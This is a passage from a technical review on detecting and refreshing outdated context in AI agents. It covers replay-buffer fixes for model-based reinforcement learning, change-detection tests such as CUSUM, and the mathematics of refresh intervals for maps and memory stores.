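This is above 2, the reward for the other target, when x is more than a third. So if we ignore distance, the agent will keep choosing the wrong target until at least two thirds of those samples are new. In a later experiment, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues found that DreamerV2 with a large buffer predicted a reward of about 2.5, which is what the formula gives if half the samples are out of date.

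Emptying the buffer causes the opposite problem. Wan and colleagues tried this at the moment of the change, which gave the agents a hint they wouldn't normally have. DreamerV2 then predicted the new reward correctly, but its predictions for everywhere else became badly wrong. All its new samples came from the zone, and training on them overwrote what the network had learned about other places, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

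A small buffer that discards its oldest samples leads to the same forgetting, only more gradually. Wan and colleagues tried many buffer sizes and other settings with a simpler neural agent, and chose the best setting partly by its score on the test itself. The agent failed even though this choice favoured it, which makes the failure more convincing. A similar agent without a neural network passed. In its model, each sample affects the predictions for only a few similar situations, so new experience in the zone hardly changes predictions elsewhere.

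### Deleting old experience near the change

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed which samples the buffer discards. An ordinary buffer deletes its oldest sample when it is full. Their method, which they call local forgetting, deletes the oldest sample from the neighbourhood of the new one, so new experience in the zone replaces old experience there and samples from elsewhere stay in the buffer.

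The agent first learns which situations are close together. It moves at random for a while, and a network learns to give similar lists of numbers to situations one action apart and different lists to others. When a new sample arrives, the software finds every stored sample within a set distance of it. If there are already enough, it deletes the oldest and adds the new one.

With this buffer, the simpler neural agent passed the test on Mountain Car and on a small grid, and both PlaNet and DreamerV2 passed on the arm. DreamerV2 now predicted a reward of about 1 for the changed target without forgetting the other target. The buffer was also much smaller, holding about 30,000 samples on Mountain Car, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer.

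The grid experiment also shows that testers should not stop too early. The agents with the two largest ordinary buffers came close to the best possible score for a while after the change, then got worse again. During that period, new samples had begun to outnumber the outdated ones near the first goal, and samples from the rest of the grid had not yet disappeared. A tester who measured only then would have passed both agents.

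Local forgetting removes outdated samples only where the agent has been since the change, which suits a test in which a single place changes. If all the floors in a building became slippery, the buffer would still hold outdated samples from every room the robot had not revisited. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues also point out that their measure of closeness stays fixed after the early training. A newly locked door can put two neighbouring rooms a long way apart, so the measure would have to change too. Their tasks were also easy to explore, and the arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target.

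### Separate models for separate regions

Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divided the world model into separate models. Their agent groups situations by the reward they bring and gives each group its own model and buffer. In every run it ended up with three groups, one for the first goal, one for the second and one for everything else. When a reward doesn't fit anything the agent has seen before, it clears the buffer for that group and retrains only that model.

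This agent passed the test and adapted much faster than one with local forgetting, although the paper shows the difference in graphs and doesn't quantify it. Keeping three full models took three times as much memory and running time as an ordinary agent. A smaller version, which shares most of one network and separates only the parts that predict reward, needed about as much of both as an ordinary agent.

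The method fits the test rather closely. The standard test changes only the reward at one goal, and the agent divides its world by reward and watches for unusual rewards. If a door were locked in a corridor that had never brought any reward, the agent would not detect the change.

Alver and colleagues also tried a harder version in which the rewards vary at random and the zone becomes slippery after the change, so that moves there go wrong 20% of the time. They report similar results. But the slipperiness has little effect on which goal is better, because the drop in average reward from 4 to 1 is enough to make the second goal the right choice. The agent with the partly frozen network could not have learned about the slipperiness, because after the change it updates only the part that predicts the reward in the affected group. Its success therefore provides almost no evidence about whether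 it can adapt when the effects of its moves change.

The tester could fix this with a small change: leave both rewards the same and lock the first goal, so that an agent inside the zone can no longer reach it. The agent would have to learn from its failed attempts that the first goal is locked, and choose the second goal from everywhere outside the zone. An agent that looks only for unusual rewards would probably fail.

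### Rules that change after one observation

The doctoral thesis *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) describes WorldCloner, a system that replaces the neural world model with a list of rules. Each rule states a condition, an action and a result. For example, if the agent has the yellow key and tries to unlock the locked door in front of it, the door unlocks. If the attempt fails, the software can immediately split or delete that rule without changing the others.

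The agent's behaviour takes much longer to change. WorldCloner chooses its actions with a separate neural network, which has to be trained on a mix of real experience and sequences simulated with the rules. The system also waits for repeated failures before it starts learning again, to avoid false alarms.

Balloch tested WorldCloner in small grid worlds against DreamerV2 and PPO, a widely used model-free method. The table shows how many real steps each agent needed after the change to reach 95% of its final performance, averaged over three runs.

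| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Lava becomes safe, which opens a shortcut | 139,000 | Never adapted | 83,000 |
| Lava becomes deadly, which closes the shortcut | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

Balloch concludes that WorldCloner adapts more efficiently than leading methods. It needed fewer real steps than PPO, but DreamerV2 needed fewer still with the new key and about as many as WorldCloner when the lava became deadly. WorldCloner needed over 200 times fewer updates to its action network than DreamerV2 in both cases, which matters if computing is the main expense. Real steps are probably the better measure for a robot that wears out its motors or annoys people while it relearns.

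A quick correction to the model may not help much. With the door, for example, the agent can learn from one failed attempt that the yellow key no longer works, but it has to experiment further to discover that the blue one does. The rules also refer to features such as the agent's position and the colour of the key, which a robot with a camera would first have to recognize.

### Changes that the agent has to discover

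DreamerV2 never found the shortcut when the lava became safe. The lava looked the same as before, and an agent that has learned to avoid it has no reason to step on it again. Its world model can therefore stay wrong indefinitely without any failed predictions. LoCA excludes this difficulty by design, since every run starts next to the change. An agent that passes may still fail in use because it never goes near the part that changed.

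A tester can separate poor exploration from poor updating or planning by testing each change twice, once with the agent starting beside the change and once with it starting from its usual point. If the agent adapts only when it starts beside the change, it needs to explore more. If it fails both times, the problem is in how it updates its model or uses the model to plan.

An agent may be slow to investigate even a visible change. In *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023) let a version of the Dreamer agent explore an empty simulated arena for 500,000 steps and then added a bright magenta ball. Although the agent was rewarded for exploring unfamiliar things, it took ten times as long to touch the ball as an agent that had the ball in its arena from the start. Animals, by contrast, investigate a new object sooner if they already know the place without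 it.

The main cause was again the replay buffer. At 20,000 steps after the ball appears, only 20,000 of 520,000 stored steps, or about 4%, come from the arena with the ball. An agent that picks its training samples at random will spend nearly all its time relearning the empty arena. Kauvar and colleagues therefore gave each sample i a priority

pᵢ = cβ^vᵢ + (|Lᵢ| + ε)^α,

where vᵢ is the number of times the agent has already trained on the sample, Lᵢ is the model's error on it, and the other letters are constants. Since β is at most 1, the first term normally shrinks each time the agent uses the sample. The agent thus trains mostly on experience that is new or hard to predict, and its performance at interacting with the ball improved more than sixfold. The method also helped DreamerV2 when the researchers removed limits on how a simulated body could move, which is a change in movement and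 not in reward.

This method might do less well on LoCA because it doesn't delete old samples. Once the model has learned that the first goal now gives a reward of 1, the old samples that show a reward of 4 become hard to predict. They could then get a high priority again and pull the predicted reward back up.

Balloch's thesis also includes a test of a later agent, DreamerV3. A simulated two-legged figure learned to walk, and then its thighs became longer or shorter. With shorter thighs, a method that chooses different samples for training the world model and for training the agent's behaviour adapted about 1.5 times as fast as random sampling, but no faster than the method of Kauvar and colleagues. Each method had five runs. Thigh length affects every step the figure takes, and the agent can practise in all the situations in which it is later scored, so the test measures how fast DreamerV3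 relearns. Unlike LoCA, it doesn't measure whether the agent can apply a local correction in places it hasn't revisited.

### Large video and language models as world models

Some planners use a large video model or a language model to predict what happens next. If the model's weights stay fixed during the task, the replay buffer is no longer the problem, and the model can get information about a change only from its input, such as a recent video clip or a written note.

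The LoCA test can still be adapted to such a system. For a warehouse robot, the tester could first check that the model plans the usual route through the east door. The tester would then add a clip of someone finding that door locked and ask for plans from several other parts of the building. Each plan should avoid the east door. Plans for trips that never used it should stay the same, because a model that starts avoiding every door has not made a local correction.

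It would also help to have the model predict what happens when the robot pushes the east door. If it predicts that the door will stay shut but still plans a route through it, the fault is in the planning. If it predicts that the door will open, it has failed to use the clip, perhaps because doors usually open in its training data. The tester should therefore include changes that agree with common experience as well as changes that go against it, as with the statements about Paris and Harare.

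## Detecting outdated context and setting a refresh interval

In everyday use, unlike in a test, nobody has a record of what changed and when, so an operator needs a signal that an entry may be out of date and a schedule for refreshing entries that no signal covers.

### Five signals and what each one misses

| Signal | Example | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Age | An assistant distrusts any contact page more than 90 days old | A page that went out of date yesterday |
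| A change in the source | A program notices that someone has edited the code but not its description | A change that never reaches the source, such as an office move that nobody has announced |
| Contradiction with live evidence | A car's camera shows no lane where the map has one | Anything beyond the sensors, and changes that the evidence only implies |
| Rising prediction error | A world model's forecasts get worse over several days | A change in a place that the system avoids |
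| Failure of an action | A robot reaches a table and finds no cup | An error that looks like a success, such as a wrong address that nobody reports |

Tracking the age of stored information and changes to its source can give a warning before the system does anything wrong. It also raises many false alarms, since most old pages are still right and most edits to a source leave the stored description true. Failed actions are more direct evidence, but by then the harm has been done. That is acceptable for a robot looking for a cup, but much less so for a car.

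A detector that looks for direct contradictions would miss the implicit conflicts that Chao and colleagues collected. Tracking prediction error would not detect that lava has become safe if the agent still avoids it.

### A warning at the start of each session

Vasilopoulos (2026), in *Codified Context*, describes a working source tracker. He built a multiplayer simulation of 108,000 lines with Claude Code, and kept 34 documents that explain its parts to the agent. The tracker is a short program that runs whenever a session starts:

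1. It reads the recent changes to the project from Git, the version-control system.
2. It looks up which part of the project each changed file belongs to, using a list that the project already keeps.
3. If the files for one part have changed and its document hasn't, it adds a warning to the text that the agent reads first.

At least twice, an outdated document led the agent to write code that conflicted with recent changes. In one case, a document on combat still named old data fields, so the agent ran the damage calculation through code the project was abandoning. The result looked correct, and the mistake appeared only in testing.

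The tracker checks which files changed but doesn't compare their contents. Unlike the reference checkers described earlier, it can therefore warn about a document even if every name in it still exists. But it would also warn after someone fixes a typo in a comment, and an unrelated edit to the document could stop it from warning. Vasilopoulos leaves comparing the contents to future work. He also doesn't report how many warnings the tracker gave or how many were justified, so his report shows that such a tracker is easy to build but not how well it works. He still reviewed all the documents every two weeks, which took 30 to 45 minutes, and estimated total upkeep at one to two hours a week.

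### Recall, false alarms and base rates

A detector's recall is the share of changed items it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of unchanged items it flags. When few items have changed, most alarms can be false even if recall is high and the false-alarm rate is low.

Suppose a store has 10,000 items, of which 100 (1%) have changed. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 90 of the changed items and 495 of the 9,900 unchanged ones. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, about 15%, are real. Changed places were much rarer for the map-change detectors for cars, so with the same recall and false-alarm rate, a far smaller share of their alarms would be real.

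Whether 15% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person checks each flagged item, they will find 90 changes in 585 checks, whereas checking the whole store would take 10,000. If each alarm makes a vehicle brake, the detector would be unusable. Running a second check with the same error rates on the flagged items would leave 81 real alarms and about 25 false ones, so 77% would be real. That assumes the two checks make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if both use the same blurred photograph.

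The high share of changed items in most benchmarks also inflates some measures, including F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. The detector above has an F1 of 0.26 when 1% of the items have changed and 0.82 when 14% have. Recall and the false-alarm rate don't depend on the share of changed items in this way, so a tester should report those two and let each operator calculate the precision.

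### Whether behaviour improves after the alarm

Detecting outdated context is of little use if the system still relies on it, like the coding agents that reported a conflict but followed the outdated file anyway. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, tested both detecting outdated memories and acting on the result. In their simulation, an agent crosses a frozen lake of 64 cells, some of which are deadly holes. Its memory has one sentence for each cell, saying whether it is safe or dangerous. The researchers changed about 14% of the cells in two or three small areas. They then showed the model the current grid, had it flag outdated sentences, and removed those before the walk began.

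The table gives the results for GPT-4o, an older model, with the current grid supplied as text. Each row covers 250 walks on the same 50 grids. The remaining walks ran out of time.

| Memory | Reached the goal | Fell into a hole |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, including outdated sentences | 14.4% | 74.4% |
| Filtered after one check of the whole memory | 16.0% | 66.0% |
| Filtered after checks of ten sentences at a time | 32.8% | 31.6% |
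| None | 28.8% | 28.0% |

Checking in small batches removed most of the harm. When Sun and Zhang then replaced the model's flags with the true answers, they detected no further improvement. Every time the agent died on a changed cell in the filtered runs, the detector had an F1 score above 0.9 for that run. Better detection was then no longer the main need, because the agent was choosing bad steps even with a nearly correct memory.

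The experiment can't show that a filtered memory is useful, because every prompt contained the whole current grid. The memory had nothing to add, so a filter could at best undo the memory's harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the goal more often with no memory (53.6%) than with a filtered one (49.6%). A fairer test would let the agent see only nearby cells, so that the memory held information the agent needed.

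Models detected outdated context much less reliably from pictures than from text. Four models averaged F1 scores above 0.88 with text, but with images of the same grids their scores ranged from 0.887 for Qwen3.6-Plus to 0.067 for GLM-5.1. When a sentence called a cell safe, GLM-5.1 flagged it 4.5% of the time if the cell was now deadly and 5.0% of the time if the sentence was still true. Its flags were evidently unrelated to the picture, though its explanations sounded confident.

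Some missed changes also matter more than others. With images, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 94.5% of the cells that had become deadly but only 63.6% of those that had become safe. Combining the two into one recall figure would hide this difference, which favours safety here but might not in another model.

### Adding up weak evidence: the CUSUM test

One failure proves little if the system sometimes fails anyway. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up such evidence until it is strong enough for an alarm. For results that are simply right or wrong, it works like this:

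1. The operator estimates the failure rate of a current entry, q₀, and chooses a failure rate that would be worth detecting, q₁. Let these be 5% and 25%.
2. Each failure scores ln(q₁/q₀) = ln 5 = 1.61, and each success scores ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)) = −0.24. These are in a ratio of about 7 to 1, so +7 and −1 will do.
3. After each checked use, the software adds the score to a running total. If the total would fall below zero, it stays at zero: Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + score).
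4. When the total reaches a threshold h, the alarm goes off.

With a threshold of 20, a run of ten uses might look like this:

| Use | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 11 | 10 | 17 | 24 |

The alarm comes at the tenth use. Stopping the total at zero prevents a long run of successes from pushing it far below zero, which would delay the alarm once the entry became stale. While the entry is current, the score averages 0.05 × 7 − 0.95 = −0.6 per use, so the total keeps returning to zero. Once the entry fails a quarter of the time, the score averages 0.25 × 7 − 0.75 = +1 per use, and the total climbs.

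A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and a longer delay. False alarms are usually measured by the average run length, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines as the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, calculated this tradeoff for these scores. With one false alarm per 160,000 uses on average, the test detects the change in 41 uses. Raising the threshold to allow only one false alarm per 3 million uses increases the delay to just 54 uses. Large stores need such long run lengths because false alarms add up across entries. If 1,000 entries each have one checked use a day, a false alarm every 160,000 uses means one every 160 days somewhere in the store.

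Many memory systems use a simpler rule that adds a vote to an entry for each success and removes one for each failure. Zhou and colleagues show that these equal weights suit only an entry that fails more than half the time after the change. An entry that fails a quarter of the time still gains more votes than it loses. Even with a ceiling on the votes, the equal-weight rule took 5.7 and 13 times as long to drop it as the +7/−1 scores did at the two false-alarm levels. Without a ceiling, the rule may never drop the entry. An idealized version of the rule in ExpeL, a published method for agent memory, has at least an 89% chance of never dropping it.

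The researchers also compared the rules on stored answers to 300 types of database question. They edited the underlying facts and checked a random tenth of the uses. Of 156 stored items that went stale, voting rules modelled on ExpeL and on ACE, another memory method, left 50% and 47% in use at the end. A CUSUM test with weights set for each item left 2%. The CUSUM test took 67 uses on average to remove a stale item, compared with about 4,000 for the voting rules.

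Those edits usually made a stored item wrong most of the time. Real changes in Wikidata from 1992 to 2016 were smaller, typically affecting only 3.3% of an item's answers in a year. On these changes, CUSUM left 37% of the stale items in service and voting left 84%. Yet the voting rules gave 3.5 points higher accuracy than a more cautious system that used CUSUM. A slightly outdated item was often still better than the small models' own reasoning, so removing it did more harm than good. An operator should therefore set q₁ near the failure rate at which the fallback becomes better, rather than at the smallest change the test could detect.

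CUSUM also needs a reliable check of each result and enough uses. An entry used once a month would take more than three years to reach 41 uses. Rarely used entries need a signal that doesn't depend on use, such as age or a change in the source.

For numerical signals such as a world model's prediction error, the software subtracts the usual average from each error and divides by the usual standard deviation to get z. It then updates the total using Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + zₙ − k). *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) gives the best k as half the rise to be detected, measured in standard deviations. If a robot's position forecasts are usually off by 10 cm, with a standard deviation of 4 cm, and a rise to 14 cm matters, then k = 0.5. A forecast that is off by 16 cm has z = 1.5 and adds 1.0 to the total.

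A delay measured in uses or samples has to be converted into time. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) points out that a delay of 60 samples is two months with daily samples and one second with 60 samples per second. But fast sampling helps less than this suggests, because the calculation treats the samples as independent. Sixty video frames of the same puddle are closer to one piece of evidence than to sixty, and a test that counts them separately will raise far more false alarms than its threshold was set to allow.

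### How fresh a store stays between refreshes

When there is no good signal that an entry is outdated, the remaining choice is how often to refresh it. *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, by Cho and Garcia-Molina, analyzes how this choice affects the freshness of copied web pages, defined as the share of stored copies that match the live pages at a given moment.

Suppose an item changes at random at a steady rate of λ times per day, and the operator refreshes it every I days. The probability that it hasn't changed by t days after a refresh is e^(−λt), which is also its expected freshness at that moment. The average over the whole interval is

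(1/I) ∫₀ᴵ e^(−λt) dt = (1 − e^(−λI))/(λI).

If an item changes once every 100 days on average, λ = 0.01 per day, and refreshing it every 30 days gives λI = 0.3. Average freshness is then (1 − 0.741)/0.3 = 86.4%, so 13.6% of such items are stale on average.

| Refresh interval | Stale on average | Stale just before a refresh |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 7 days | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 30 days | 13.6% | 25.9% |
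| 90 days | 34.1% | 59.3% |

For short intervals, the average stale share is roughly λI/2, so halving the interval roughly halves the stale share. Cho and Garcia-Molina calculate that λI must be below 0.46 to keep 80% of the items fresh on average, which means refreshing about twice as often as the items change. Refreshing randomly picked items at the same overall rate, instead of each item at a regular interval, lowers average freshness to 1/(1 + λI). In the monthly example, this raises the stale share from 13.6% to 23.1%.

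In this model, refreshing items in proportion to how often they change can waste most of the effort. Cho and Garcia-Molina take five items that change one, two, three, four and five times a day, with five refreshes a day to share among them. The best allocation is 1.15, 1.36, 1.35, 1.14 and zero refreshes a day, in that order. The last item gets none because it would soon be out of date again. For a copy of the web with an average of one refresh per page per month, they estimated a freshness of 12% with refreshes in proportion to the rate of change, 57% with equal refreshes and 62% with the best allocation.

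This counts every item as equally important. If people ask most about the item that changes fastest, giving it no refreshes would make no sense, and the system should look it up live instead of storing it. In the same way, HD maps already leave out the fast-changing layers that Wijaya and colleagues describe.

### Where steady, independent change fails

Cho and Garcia-Molina checked their assumption by visiting about 720,000 pages on 270 popular sites every day for four months in 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely followed the predicted pattern. But daily visits can't show how often a page changes within a day, and four months is too short to test pages that change once a year. Company policies, road layouts and furniture may also change in a different pattern from popular websites.

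The formula's assumption that changes happen at random fails most obviously when they follow a calendar. Suppose a price list changes on the first of every month. A monthly refresh on the second leaves the stored copy stale for about one day in thirty, or 3% of the time. A monthly refresh on the last day of the month leaves it stale about 97% of the time. The formula gives 37% in both cases. Li and Loguinov, in *Stochastic Models of Pull-Based Data Replication in P2P Systems*, derive the chance of finding fresh content without assuming this kind of random change, but an operator who knows the date of the next price list can schedule the refresh by that date without a model.

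Changes also come in groups. When a company reorganizes, fifty pages may go out of date in one afternoon. The long-run average may still be right, but the share of stale pages that week will be far above it. People are more likely to ask about something that has just changed, so the share of stale answers can be higher than the share of stale pages.

One average rate for the whole store can also mislead. If a tenth of the items change every ten days and the rest never change, the average is still one change per 100 days. A monthly refresh then leaves 6.8% of the items stale, half of what the formula gives for a uniform store. But all the stale items are in the fast-changing tenth, where 68% are stale. Estimates of λ from infrequent checks also tend to be too low, since two changes between checks look like one.

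### From the break-even share to an interval

The delivery robot in the earlier example gained 20 points from its map on unchanged tasks and lost 30 on changed ones, so it breaks even when 40% of tasks have changed. If each task depends on one map entry, and an entry changes once per 100 days on average, the share of changed tasks reaches 40% when 1 − e^(−0.01t) = 0.4, which is 51 days after a survey. After that, the robot would do better without the map.

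The limit applies to the stale share on any given day, not to the average over the interval. With a survey every 100 days, the robot would do worse with its map than without it for the last 49 days of each interval, even though the average stale share of 37% looks safe. The limit is much shorter when a task depends on many entries, falling to only 5 days for ten entries that change independently. If collisions count for more, as in the harshest version of the earlier example, the break-even share is 20/130, and the limit for a single entry falls to about 17 days.

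The best interval is usually well short of the limit, because every stale task loses points long before the map becomes useless. Let n be the number of tasks per day, d the loss on a stale task compared with a fresh one, and c the cost of a survey, measured in failed tasks. With short intervals, the daily cost is about

c/I + ndλI/2,

which is lowest at I = √(2c/(ndλ)). For the robot, d is 50 points, or 0.5 of a task. With 100 tasks a day and a survey that costs as much as 20 failed tasks, the best interval is √(40/0.5), or about 9 days. Because of the square root, a survey that costs four times as much only doubles the interval. An operator who has just a rough idea of the cost and the rate of change can therefore still get a reasonable answer.

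### Adding a detector and a fallback

Suppose the robot also has a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, and works without the map whenever the alarm goes off. On changed tasks, it loses 30 points only on the 10% that the detector misses, or 3 points on average. On unchanged tasks, false alarms reduce its gain from 20 points to 19. The break-even share rises to 19/(19 + 3), or 86%, and the limit rises from 51 days to about 200.

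The best interval changes much less, from about 9 days to 13. A robot that recognizes a stale entry avoids the harm but still lacks the help of a current one. A detector therefore gives good protection when a survey is late, but surveys are still needed. The interval could be longer if the robot corrected the entry after each alarm, as some of the household robots did after finding an object gone, because later tasks would then have a current entry.

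Two different signals can also each catch changes that the other misses. Zhou and colleagues compared two systems. One dropped stored answers only when notified of a change, and the other also ran the CUSUM test.

| Changes announced | Stale answers per 10,000 questions, notices only | With the CUSUM test as well |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 125 | 13 |
| 50% | 325 | 28 |
| None | 810 | 66 |

When every change came with a notice, the combined system gave no stale answers. The reduction of about 90% in the other cases depends on checking a sample of answers exactly, which is realistic for database queries and program code. For an assistant that gives travel advice, the only check may be an occasional complaint, so the second signal would be much weaker.

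The fallback also needs its own test. The 19 and 3 points above hold only if the robot does as well after an alarm as it does when it starts without a map. A robot that gets the alarm halfway down a blocked corridor may do worse.

### What a test report should state

The report needs to give the gain on unchanged tasks, the loss on changed tasks and the detector's two error rates separately, with the number of tasks behind each figure. Another operator can then reuse the results in a building that changes faster or slower. The entries below are for an invented test of the delivery robot.

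| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Store | Floor map from the survey of 3 March, with the versions of the map and the robot's software |
| Change applied | On 14 April, staff moved 40 of 200 desks and closed one corridor while the robot was charging |
| Controls | The same tasks with the old map, a new map and no map, in the old and new layouts |
| Tasks | 60 that the change affects and 60 that it doesn't, on four floors, with results for each floor |
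| Outcomes | Successes, trips to an old location, other failures, requests for help and collisions, each as a count; extra distance travelled |
| Detector | Recall for moved desks and for the closed corridor, false alarms on unchanged tasks, and the delay from the first camera view of the change |
| After an alarm | How often the robot finished the task, and how that compares with having no map |
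| Rate of change | One change per entry per 100 days, from six months of maintenance records, with any busy periods noted |
| Refresh rule | A survey every 13 days and after every office move; after an alarm, no use of that entry until a new survey confirms it |
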